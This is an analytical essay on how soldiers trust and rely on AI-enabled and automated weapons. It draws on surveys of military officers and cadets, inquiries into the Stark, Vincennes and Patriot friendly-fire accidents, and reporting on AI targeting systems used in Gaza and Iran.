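In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied randomly in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died, and how many soldiers it saved. After each description, the officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

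Fully autonomous technologies received an average trust rating of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for those in which people and machines shared control. The officers also trusted entirely manual technologies less than those with shared control, so they were not simply averse to automation. Raising precision from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 0.11. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust fell by 0.31 when deaths rose from at most two to the highest number in the survey. This drop was more than three times the effect of full autonomy, although the comparison depends on how high a number the researcher chose.

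Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their average trust was slightly above 0.5, the neutral point on his scale, even for fully autonomous technologies. Average trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. The answers were fairly stable, with ratings agreeing 87% of the time when officers saw the same description twice.

One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. Even that standard may be too low. In the hypothetical town with 100 enemies and 900 protected people, an aid that labels 95% of each group correctly would flag 140 people as enemies. Of those, 45 would be protected people, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

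These ratings may not measure trust alone. Lushenko defines trust as a belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected, and distinguishes it from judgements of legitimacy. But international regulation raised the ratings by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, even though a rule does not by itself make a sensor more accurate. An officer might expect a weapon to work as designed and still give it a low rating because it kills too many civilians. An officer who doubts that the weapon works may switch it off, but one who objects to its effects may use it readily against a target away from civilians.

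In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko presented the survey as evidence about the battlefield. His later 2026 article presents it as evidence about strategic decisions. The battlefield reading fits better because the officers rated technologies for purposes such as conducting strikes and relaying communications.

In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko reports another survey that he ran at the two colleges that month, which asked about support as well as trust. Officers' trust was 18.8% lower than in a baseline group when the AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight. They supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that they would not choose. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part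 2)*, with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, he attributes this to senior leaders who describe AI as decisive for future wars. An army could therefore buy a weapon with its officers' support and later discover that they do not want to depend on it.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey of nine descriptions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets were more trusting than the officers and more willing to work with less accurate technologies, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This is the clearest sign of possible misuse in the American surveys, because extra false identifications put civilians and friendly troops at risk whether or not the mission succeeds.

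*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examines the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Kahn and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how armed forces should use and oversee it. In the podcast, Sparrow warns against deferring to young people just because they grew up with digital technology. Their familiarity with it may have shown them that old fears were silly, or made them less critical than they should be.

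### When refusal is sound judgement

Most people in these surveys rated weapons they had never used, but the soldiers in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) worked with armed drones and four-legged robots or watched demonstrations of them. The researchers gathered data from 114 US soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events that included a virtual battlefield, mock battles and live-fire trials. They designed a questionnaire that let soldiers choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire.

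The researchers were still analysing the data and reported no levels of trust. They found that their questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, because the answers reflected several separate things, including whether the machine followed the mission plan, whether it was dangerous and how it compared with a soldier. Two soldiers might both say they distrust a robot, but if one expects it to get lost and the other expects it to shoot a comrade, they need different reassurance.

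The live-fire trial of the drones ended when all three had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. These failures would have given soldiers good reason to trust the machines less.

A robot that passes its trials may still not deserve much trust. Suppose that soldiers make a serious mistake in 2% of attempts at a task, and a new robot completes 20 trials without one. A robot that fails 1% of the time would pass all 20 trials about 82% of the time, but one that fails 5% of the time would pass them all about 36% of the time. The trials therefore give soldiers only weak evidence that the robot is better than they are, and no evidence about untested conditions. If its true failure rate is 1%, refusing it will lead to more deaths, and an analyst who later learns the rate could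 call the refusal disuse, even though it was reasonable given what the soldiers knew. More trials would help soldiers more than encouragement to trust the robot.

Dutch personnel described a similar caution in buying weapons. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis at Radboud University (Schipper, 2025), drew on 11 interviews about autonomous weapons and the Royal Netherlands Army. The interviewees were four operational commanders, two policymakers, two legal advisers, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander, whose interview came from a related study. One said that if suppliers could not clearly demonstrate explainability or traceability, "we will not buy or use it". This interviewee was demanding evidence more than expressing a dislike of machines. However, an explanation does not show how often a weapon fails, and a weapon that nobody can fully explain may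 still perform well in tests.

Interviewees also saw danger in refusing autonomous weapons. They said the army was pursuing autonomy mainly to increase its combat power and keep its personnel safe. Jamming can cut the radio link to a remotely controlled weapon, and a few soldiers may have to cover a large area. One interviewee thought that an army without autonomous weapons would be "completely slaughtered", and that this would itself be unethical. The interviewees were only eleven people chosen for their expertise, so their answers cannot show what most Dutch soldiers think. Several were also helping to introduce the technology, so they may have been more inclined than ordinary infantry to see autonomy as protection.

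### From stated trust to behaviour

A soldier's stated trust can help predict a choice the soldier is free to make, such as which of two available aircraft to request. It is less useful when a commander has already decided. A cadet who says they would not deploy beside a robot may have to anyway, and an officer who trusts a weapon may have orders not to fire it. Willingness to deploy with a robot also differs from reliance on it, because a soldier could accept a robot in the platoon and then veto every attack it proposes.

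People who rate AI highly also do not necessarily defer to it. The American cadets in Lushenko's survey were more trusting than senior officers, but the West Point cadets seldom followed an AI's wrong advice. These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the groups and tasks were different. A cadet can be optimistic about AI in general and still reject an AI's identification of a particular aircraft as hostile. Researchers would have to measure attitudes and behaviour in the same people to learn how closely the two correspond.

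Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that accompany real decisions. Soldiers may also give the answer they think their service expects, whether that is enthusiasm for AI or insistence on human control. Loyalty can also distort what they say after an operation. Schipper's interviewees said soldiers may feel that reporting truthfully means turning in a comrade. One recalled that the first reports on the Dutch air strike at Hawija, in Iraq, listed collateral damage as "none" when the accurate entry would have been "unknown". An operator who approved a target without checking it would have similar reasons not to mention that in an interview.

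### Those who fire and those they protect

The ground controllers who preferred crewed aircraft were among the people the air strikes were meant to protect. Drone operators were prominent among those who contested the finding, according to Modern War Institute. A drone crew knows its own training and what its cameras can show, while a controller knows what it is like to wait for help under fire and sees where the weapons land. Their interests also differ, because the crew has a professional reputation to defend and the controller could die if the crew makes a mistake. Neither group's opinion settles which aircraft is safer. That would require comparing how quickly and accurately each type supported troops in similar fights, including how often it hit those troops.

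People who would stand near a weapon may also worry about different failures than people who would be held accountable for it. The Australian cadets rated loss of control as important more often than accountability. Some of Schipper's interviewees, who included lawyers and policymakers, argued at length that nobody can punish a machine. Part of this contrast may come from the questions, because Schipper designed his interviews around oversight and accountability.

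Soldiers who are concerned for their own side can also care about civilians. In Lushenko's survey, trust declined once civilian deaths exceeded about 20, regardless of how much the technology contributed to the mission. One officer was nevertheless willing to accept civilian casualties if a system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another officer might require ten soldiers saved for each civilian killed, and the two would then disagree about when to use a weapon they trusted equally.

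Lushenko argues that the officers' answers contradict Renic and Schwarz's claim that such technologies erode moral restraint. The answers are weak evidence against that claim, because officers who say in a questionnaire that they value restraint could still lose that restraint after months of approving strikes.

None of these surveys included civilians in war zones, whom these weapons could protect or kill. Henschke expects that civilians would distrust a force that they believed was letting AI make its decisions, even if the force obeyed the law. His prediction may be more accurate for some weapons than for others. People in a city under missile attack might welcome an automatic interceptor but fear an automatic weapon that searched their streets for fighters.

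## Investigations of past accidents

An accident inquiry can require soldiers to explain mistakes they would not volunteer in an interview, and investigators can sometimes check their answers against the weapon's recordings. The best-documented cases come from air defence, where crews have worked with automatic weapons for decades.

### USS *Stark*, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. The ship carried a Phalanx, an automatic radar-guided gun that protects warships from missiles. According to the inquiry report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form, the gun was on standby throughout the attack, and the *Stark* never fired a weapon.

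The crew knew about the fighter well in advance. A radar aircraft was tracking it, and another American ship repeatedly reported by radio that it was flying the way Iraqi aircraft did when they attacked ships. Nearly an hour before the missiles hit, the captain told the officer in charge of the combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons, to keep a close eye on it. The last few minutes went as follows:

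| Time | The Iraqi fighter | The *Stark*'s crew |
|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | Is 43 nautical miles away | An operator asks to send the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship, 32.5 nautical miles away | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | The officer in charge sees the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning |
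| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | An operator sends two warnings, and a sailor goes to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | | Both missiles hit |

The operator asked to send the warning shortly before the fighter came close enough to fire an Exocet, which had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. The officers expected the aircraft to fly past and were preparing to collect data for a routine report. The sailor who operated the Phalanx had left for the toilet at 20:50 and had not come back. When the officer in charge finally sent someone to the weapons control console, the ship's second-in-command was sitting at it and had to get up.

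The crew left the gun on standby that night because they misjudged the aircraft and saw no need for a weapon, not because they distrusted the gun, though this still fits the definition of disuse. The decision not to run the Phalanx in automatic mode came earlier and had a better reason. The captain, Glenn Brindel, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the gun might have shot at harmless low-flying aircraft. It was sensible to avoid that risk in a busy gulf where attacks on American ships were rare. But the crew could have put an operator at the gun's console, or sent the warning at 43 miles, without endangering anyone.

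Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. It is less certain that the Phalanx gun alone would have done so. The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for training or calibration since 22 March. The missiles came from about 30 degrees off the port bow, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. If the gun could not have hit the missiles, switching it on would have saved nobody, and the errors that mattered were the late warning, the late decoys and the failure to turn.

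### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the data Aegis recorded on tape with what the crew remembered.

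The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between the first radar detection and the missiles' impact. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. The ship launched the missiles when the aircraft was 10 miles away.

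By then the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The tapes show something else.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | Up to 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
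| Course | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

The F-14 label came from a separate display that showed replies to the ship's electronic identification challenge. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but he had to move the area being challenged by hand to follow the aircraft, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Investigators think the weather carried a reply unusually far from a military aircraft on the ground, and that he attributed this reply to the airliner. He announced an F-14, and most of the air-defence team accepted it. When one officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

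It is harder to explain why several people thought the aircraft was descending. One petty officer repeatedly called out falling altitudes, though the readout at his station would have shown the aircraft climbing. Investigators suggest he may have confused range with altitude, or that stress led him to interpret what he saw as the attack he expected. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. He later said of the men who made them, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens the captain was watching could not display altitude.

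The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether these mistakes caused the passengers' deaths. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, and that one altitude report was unlikely to have decided the outcome. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. Crist and Fogarty have the better case, because Rogers had already waited once for lack of evidence, and a climbing aircraft would have given him another reason to wait. But as Crowe pointed out, an aircraft at that height and range could still have attacked.

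#### Did the system identify an airliner?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Georgetown research centre CSET, states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. Aegis did correctly show that the aircraft was climbing, but it did not identify it as civilian. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system recorded a Mode III signal, but military aircraft can send that signal as well as civilian ones, and Iranian military aircraft had done so. Before the mistaken F-14 report, the only label the *Vincennes* gave the aircraft was "unknown-assumed enemy", which an operator had assigned.

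The investigators of the *Vincennes* accident describe no distrust of Aegis, although Kahn and colleagues present the accident as harm from a bias against automation. It would have been a textbook case of disuse if the software had displayed "airliner" and the crew had overruled it. Instead, the crew failed to look at correct altitude data, which was disuse in effect, and believed a single reply on the identification display, which was closer to misuse. Most of all, they trusted one another. The admiral who approved the attack from his flagship in Bahrain had no usable live data from the *Vincennes*, and investigators found that his confidence in Aegis contributed to his approval. He may therefore have relied too much on the system, even though the crew used it too little.

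The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Its captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and two of his sailors recalled recognising it as a regular civilian flight. The available equipment therefore allowed people to judge the aircraft correctly. But the *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

#### From one error to the other

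After the attack on the *Stark*, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that a captain did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the influences on Rogers's decision. Brindel and his weapons officer had to leave the Navy, though without courts martial, whereas Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone on the *Vincennes*, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the withdrawal of the one letter of censure that Crist had issued. This difference in treatment may have been fair, because the two crews had behaved very differently. Even so, an officer who compared the two cases could conclude that holding fire was riskier than firing, both for the ship and for the officer's career.

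The crew's recent experience also gave them reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet the nearby Oman control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week, and the ships challenged almost none of them. Even correctly identifying an aircraft as an Iranian F-14 would have left considerable doubt about the pilot's intent, although the gunfight made an attack more likely than usual. Ships had challenged seven F-14s in recent weeks, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February, by F-4s.

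### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot batteries later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that can work at several levels of automation. Its software can label each object from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification challenge. In semi-automatic mode, the system ranks the threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at any object that meets its settings unless an operator stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile.

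The Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. British investigators found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed and that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting seemed dangerous. In the case of the F/A-18, the software misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

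John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army who studied the accidents, described the crews' attitude as "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In semi-automatic mode, a person had to confirm the attack, and in at least one of the accidents someone confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. According to Kahn and colleagues, critics attributed the crews' trust partly to training that consisted of rote drills and gave them little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged this trust. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the system's operating philosophy, displays and software.

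Where friendly flights greatly outnumber missiles, a system with a good record against missiles may still often be wrong when it labels something a missile. Operators who have trained mainly on simulated missile attacks will have seen hardly any false alarms and have no reason to expect many.

The Tornado accident counts as misuse only if the operators could have done better in the minute they had. They probably could have, by waiting or checking with other units, but their training had not prepared them to look for false alarms. The Army had made automation the default without preparing crews to supervise it, so its part in the accident fits Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse".

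The crews became somewhat more cautious after the loss of the Tornado. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person readied them. When a false ballistic missile appeared on 2 April, a commander ordered the launchers readied as a precaution. The system was still in automatic mode and immediately fired at what turned out to be the F/A-18. If this account is right, nobody had approved the system's identification of that aircraft as a missile. The people in charge thought they would still decide whether to fire, but automatic mode had left that decision to the software.

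### Accidents that are harder to classify

Some deaths do not result from operators trusting a weapon too much or too little. In October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, an anti-aircraft gun swung outside its safe arc and fired on soldiers beside it, killing nine. The official inquiry blamed a small pin that had sheared in the mechanism for switching between hand and motor control, though early news reports had speculated about a computer fault. More sceptical operators would not have prevented the deaths, but a stronger pin or a solid stop that kept the barrels from turning towards people might have.

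In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg*, of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew of the downed jet survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the group, which had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the jet as another cruise missile.

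Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found rapid missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy, in a statement quoted by Janes, blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough. The officer on the *Vincennes* had suggested that the aircraft was commercial, but not in a way that stopped anyone.

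Those causes do not establish whether this was misuse. It was misuse if the combat system proposed the cruise-missile label and the crew accepted it despite contrary evidence. If a sailor chose the label, the error resembles the one on the *Vincennes*. If equipment failures had removed the evidence that would have identified the jet, the crew may have had little chance to do better, with or without automation.

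The 2026 war with Iran has also produced friendly fire, but these cases provide even less evidence about reliance. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and announced an investigation. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed press reports, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. If so, a pilot may have made the decision to fire, and the incident should not be counted as a failure of automated air defence.

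On 4 December, a US aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot ejected. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the US military called this "incorrect targeting". Neither that phrase nor the loss shows whether a person or software misidentified the F-16.

### What training and doctrine can change

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both label aircraft automatically, and both can fire without a person's approval if the crew selects that setting. Kahn and colleagues therefore compare the two services to study how an organisation shapes its operators' reliance on such systems. The Army made automatic engagement the default. The Navy has several qualified sailors take part in identifying each aircraft, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and teaches them that identification equipment can fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army inclined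 its crews towards the system and the Navy towards human judgement, and that both approaches can end in disaster.

The comparison is good evidence that operators of the same technology can have very different jobs, but weaker evidence about which approach is safer. Patriot crews in 2003 were guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to deliberate than an airliner approaching at 385 knots. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues cite also dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it may reflect lessons from that accident and cannot show what the crew had learned beforehand.

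The manual also shows that crews who doubt a machine are not necessarily slower to fire. It warns that identification equipment may malfunction, but instructs crews who are short of time and have no correct reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An airliner whose equipment has failed is then in danger because the people in charge have been told to assume it is hostile. An army could keep automatic labelling and still be more careful by requiring a second source before firing on anything that might be an aircraft. For the safety of the people on board, the default for uncertain cases may matter more than whether a person or a computer applies it.

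Fogarty recommended that some of the target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian identification signals, close to simulated attackers. A crew that trains this way experiences the consequences of firing too readily as well as those of waiting. The *Vincennes* had some practice of this kind in May 1988, when its crew had to pick out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic during an exercise in the Philippines. It had also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the Navy deployed it early. Investigators nonetheless judged the ship adequately trained, so a crew can meet a formal standard with too little practice or the wrong kind.

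Other remedies would change the equipment. Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification challenge follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to separate crucial information from the rest. These changes address two specific failures on the *Vincennes* without relying on a frightened crew to be more vigilant. They would not have helped the *Stark*, whose officers had enough information but did not act on it.

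### Hindsight and missing counts

Anyone who reads about the *Vincennes* already knows that the aircraft was an airliner, so the altitude readout seems the obvious thing to check. Rogers had to choose what to check while gunboats were closing on his ship. The fighter's turn in the *Stark* attack is just as conspicuous in retrospect, but the crew had good reason to expect a harmless pass, because an Iraqi attack on an American ship would have been extraordinary. A fair test of either crew would give other crews the same information at the same pace, without telling them the outcome.

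Hindsight can also distort witnesses' memories. Several members of the *Vincennes*'s crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, and one said he could not get the figure out of his mind. The tapes show that the aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell toward the sea. Without the recordings, investigators would have had several sincere but false accounts of the aircraft diving before the ship fired. The recordings were still incomplete. They showed what data the system held, but investigators could not recover what the captain and his adviser had selected on their own consoles, and so could not establish everything the two men saw.

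Inquiries also begin with a bad outcome. If an operator approves a wrong label but the missile misses, or an aircraft turns away before the crew fires, there may be no inquiry. An operator's correct decision to overrule a machine is even less likely to be recorded. Accident reports will therefore contain many cases of misplaced trust and doubt, whether such errors occur in one decision in ten or one in a hundred thousand.

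Choosing what to count is also difficult. At 1,775 flights a week, about 92,000 airliners a year would have passed through the Oman control centre. One shootdown looks very rare against that total because most of those flights gave warship crews no cause for concern. A more useful figure would be the number of times a crew faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching, not answering, and close enough to attack. One wrongful shootdown in 1,000 such encounters would mean that crews usually judged well, while one in three would mean that their judgement was alarmingly poor. To show whether a stricter rule for firing would save more people than it put at risk, the count would also have to include real attacks and how many of them crews stopped.

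## Reports from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Most public knowledge of AI targeting in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran comes from journalists, whose sources are often anonymous, and from Ukrainian examinations of Russian wreckage. Hardly any public evidence from these wars is as good as what the investigators of the *Vincennes* accident had, since they had the ship's tapes and could question its crew.

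Of the cases below, only the two attacks in Ukraine involved autonomous weapons. In Gaza and Iran, software proposed or described targets, and people decided what to attack.

| Case | Type of system | What people decided | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, Gaza | Decision aid | Whether to approve each person it marked | An unknown share of civilian deaths |
| Maven, Minab, February 2026 | Decision aid | Probably, whether to strike the site | 150 to 175 people killed, most of them children |
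| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Chatbot used as a decision aid | Whether to board the ship | None, because officials stopped the operation |
| Bakhmut, about 2024 | Autonomous weapon | Which area to attack | At least two soldiers killed |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Autonomous weapon, according to Ukrainian investigators | Which petrol station to attack | Three civilians killed |

### Gaza

Abraham (2024) reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. His sources were Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list held as many as 37,000 names at one point.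 The officers said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate, but that they spent only seconds on each name.

According to an extract on Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

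All these details come from unnamed people, and Fortune could not verify them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but it says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

In both accounts a person approves each strike, so they conflict less than they seem to. An officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm a target's sex has formally made the decision. The accounts differ on whether that approval involved any judgement. Records of what officers opened on their screens, and for how long, could settle much of this disagreement, but the military has not released any.

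#### What 20 seconds per name would mean

One person reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would need about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take almost 6,170 hours, which 50 people could complete in just over three working weeks. If the reported figures are right, the army could probably have spent longer on each name. Fortune's summary instead attributes the haste to the low importance of most people on the list.

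This calculation has limits. The 37,000 were people the software marked, and Nover puts the number of targets the army struck with its help only in the "thousands". Reviews may also have piled up in the first weeks, when trained analysts were scarce. Ten minutes also might not be enough to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group.

The 10% error rate is also ambiguous. Gaza has about two million people, so if Lavender had wrongly marked 10% of the civilians it scored, its list would have held close to 200,000 civilians. The figure must therefore be closer to the share of marked people who were not militants, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. Even this estimate depends on who counted as a militant. According to Fortune, the dataset behind the scores included some civil defence workers. If the army labelled such workers as militants and used similar labels to test the system,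 it would have counted some wrongly marked rescue workers as correct identifications.

Checking that a target is male would have caught few of these errors. If one in ten of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women or girls, the check would remove 370 people and leave 3,330 men, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 9%. An officer who checked nothing else would have no real evidence of their own about whether the remaining people were correctly marked.

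On the benchmark used earlier, someone who considers a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed enemy would be indifferent about approving a name with a 90% chance of being correct. Any expected harm to bystanders would make them reject the strike. An officer who gave a wrongful attack less weight would approve it, and that alone would not show a bias towards machines. The failure to look for better evidence is a stronger sign of bias, because another few minutes might have changed the odds.

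#### Commanders' thresholds

Abraham attributed the bombing both to a "permissive policy for casualties" and to weak oversight of the software. These causes can account for very different numbers of deaths. Suppose that an army carries out 1,000 strikes, that 10% of the targets are misidentified, and that each strike kills five bystanders, the most its commanders will accept. The strikes would kill 100 misidentified people and 5,000 bystanders. Catching every misidentification would spare those 100 people and the 500 bystanders near them, while lowering the limit to one bystander per strike would spare 4,000 bystanders.

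In this example, thousands of civilians would die even if operators never trusted the software too much. The actual limits in Gaza may have been higher or lower, and without knowing them, nobody can tell how many civilians died because of mistaken identifications and how many died as accepted collateral damage.

Commanders may have set the tolerance for identification errors too. If the officers' account is accurate, the army knew about the 10% error rate and still approved the lists without requiring a thorough check. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each name was therefore following a policy, and may have doubted the software. This would make the reporting consistent with the experiments in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when software had proposed them. The reports are therefore better evidence of abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, than of misuse by individual reviewers.

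### Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a command-and-control system from the software company Palantir that helps them find and select targets. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled a coordinated barrage against 1,000 targets on the first day. The Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,000 in 24 hours.

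A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent much longer than that reviewing each target. Planners could have prepared many of the strikes weeks earlier. Even in a single eight-hour shift, 125 people could have reviewed all thousand targets if each person spent an hour on each one. Judging the reviews would require knowing when they took place, how many people did them and what those people could see. Official information on these points is scarce. The host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast complained that the government will not tell the public what its main military AI systems do, or whether they work.

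#### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war in Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) notes that other reports range from 150 to 175 dead, including at least 123 children. Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed.

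The strike and its large death toll are well documented, but the account of its causes comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. According to Erfan's newsletter, which is openly hostile to the administration, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts had hit an office responsible for protecting civilians. Newsweek says press reports also cited ignored warnings. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

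Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company could be right in the narrow sense that, if a database listed the school as a military site, software that passed the entry on may have worked as designed. But the designers are still responsible for their decision about whether Maven should recommend a site without checking the age of the intelligence about it.

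Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is likely, but it would not rule out over-reliance on the software. If the operator who approved the strike opened the same old image and database entry that the software had used, the operator would have made the same mistake, and the record would show a target with two confirmations. If no newer information was available in time, the operator could hardly have done better, and the approval would not count as misuse. If a recent photograph showed a playground, or a colleague had warned that children used the building, the case for calling it misuse would be much stronger.

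Keating reports that Palantir later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could prevent some errors of the kind officials described. Suppose 20 sites on a list have changed use since they were photographed, and newer photographs exist for 15 of them. A second review could catch those 15. For the other five, it would review the same old evidence and reach the same wrong answer, and an operator who knew about the second review might see even less reason to check. Maven therefore also has to tell operators how old the evidence is.

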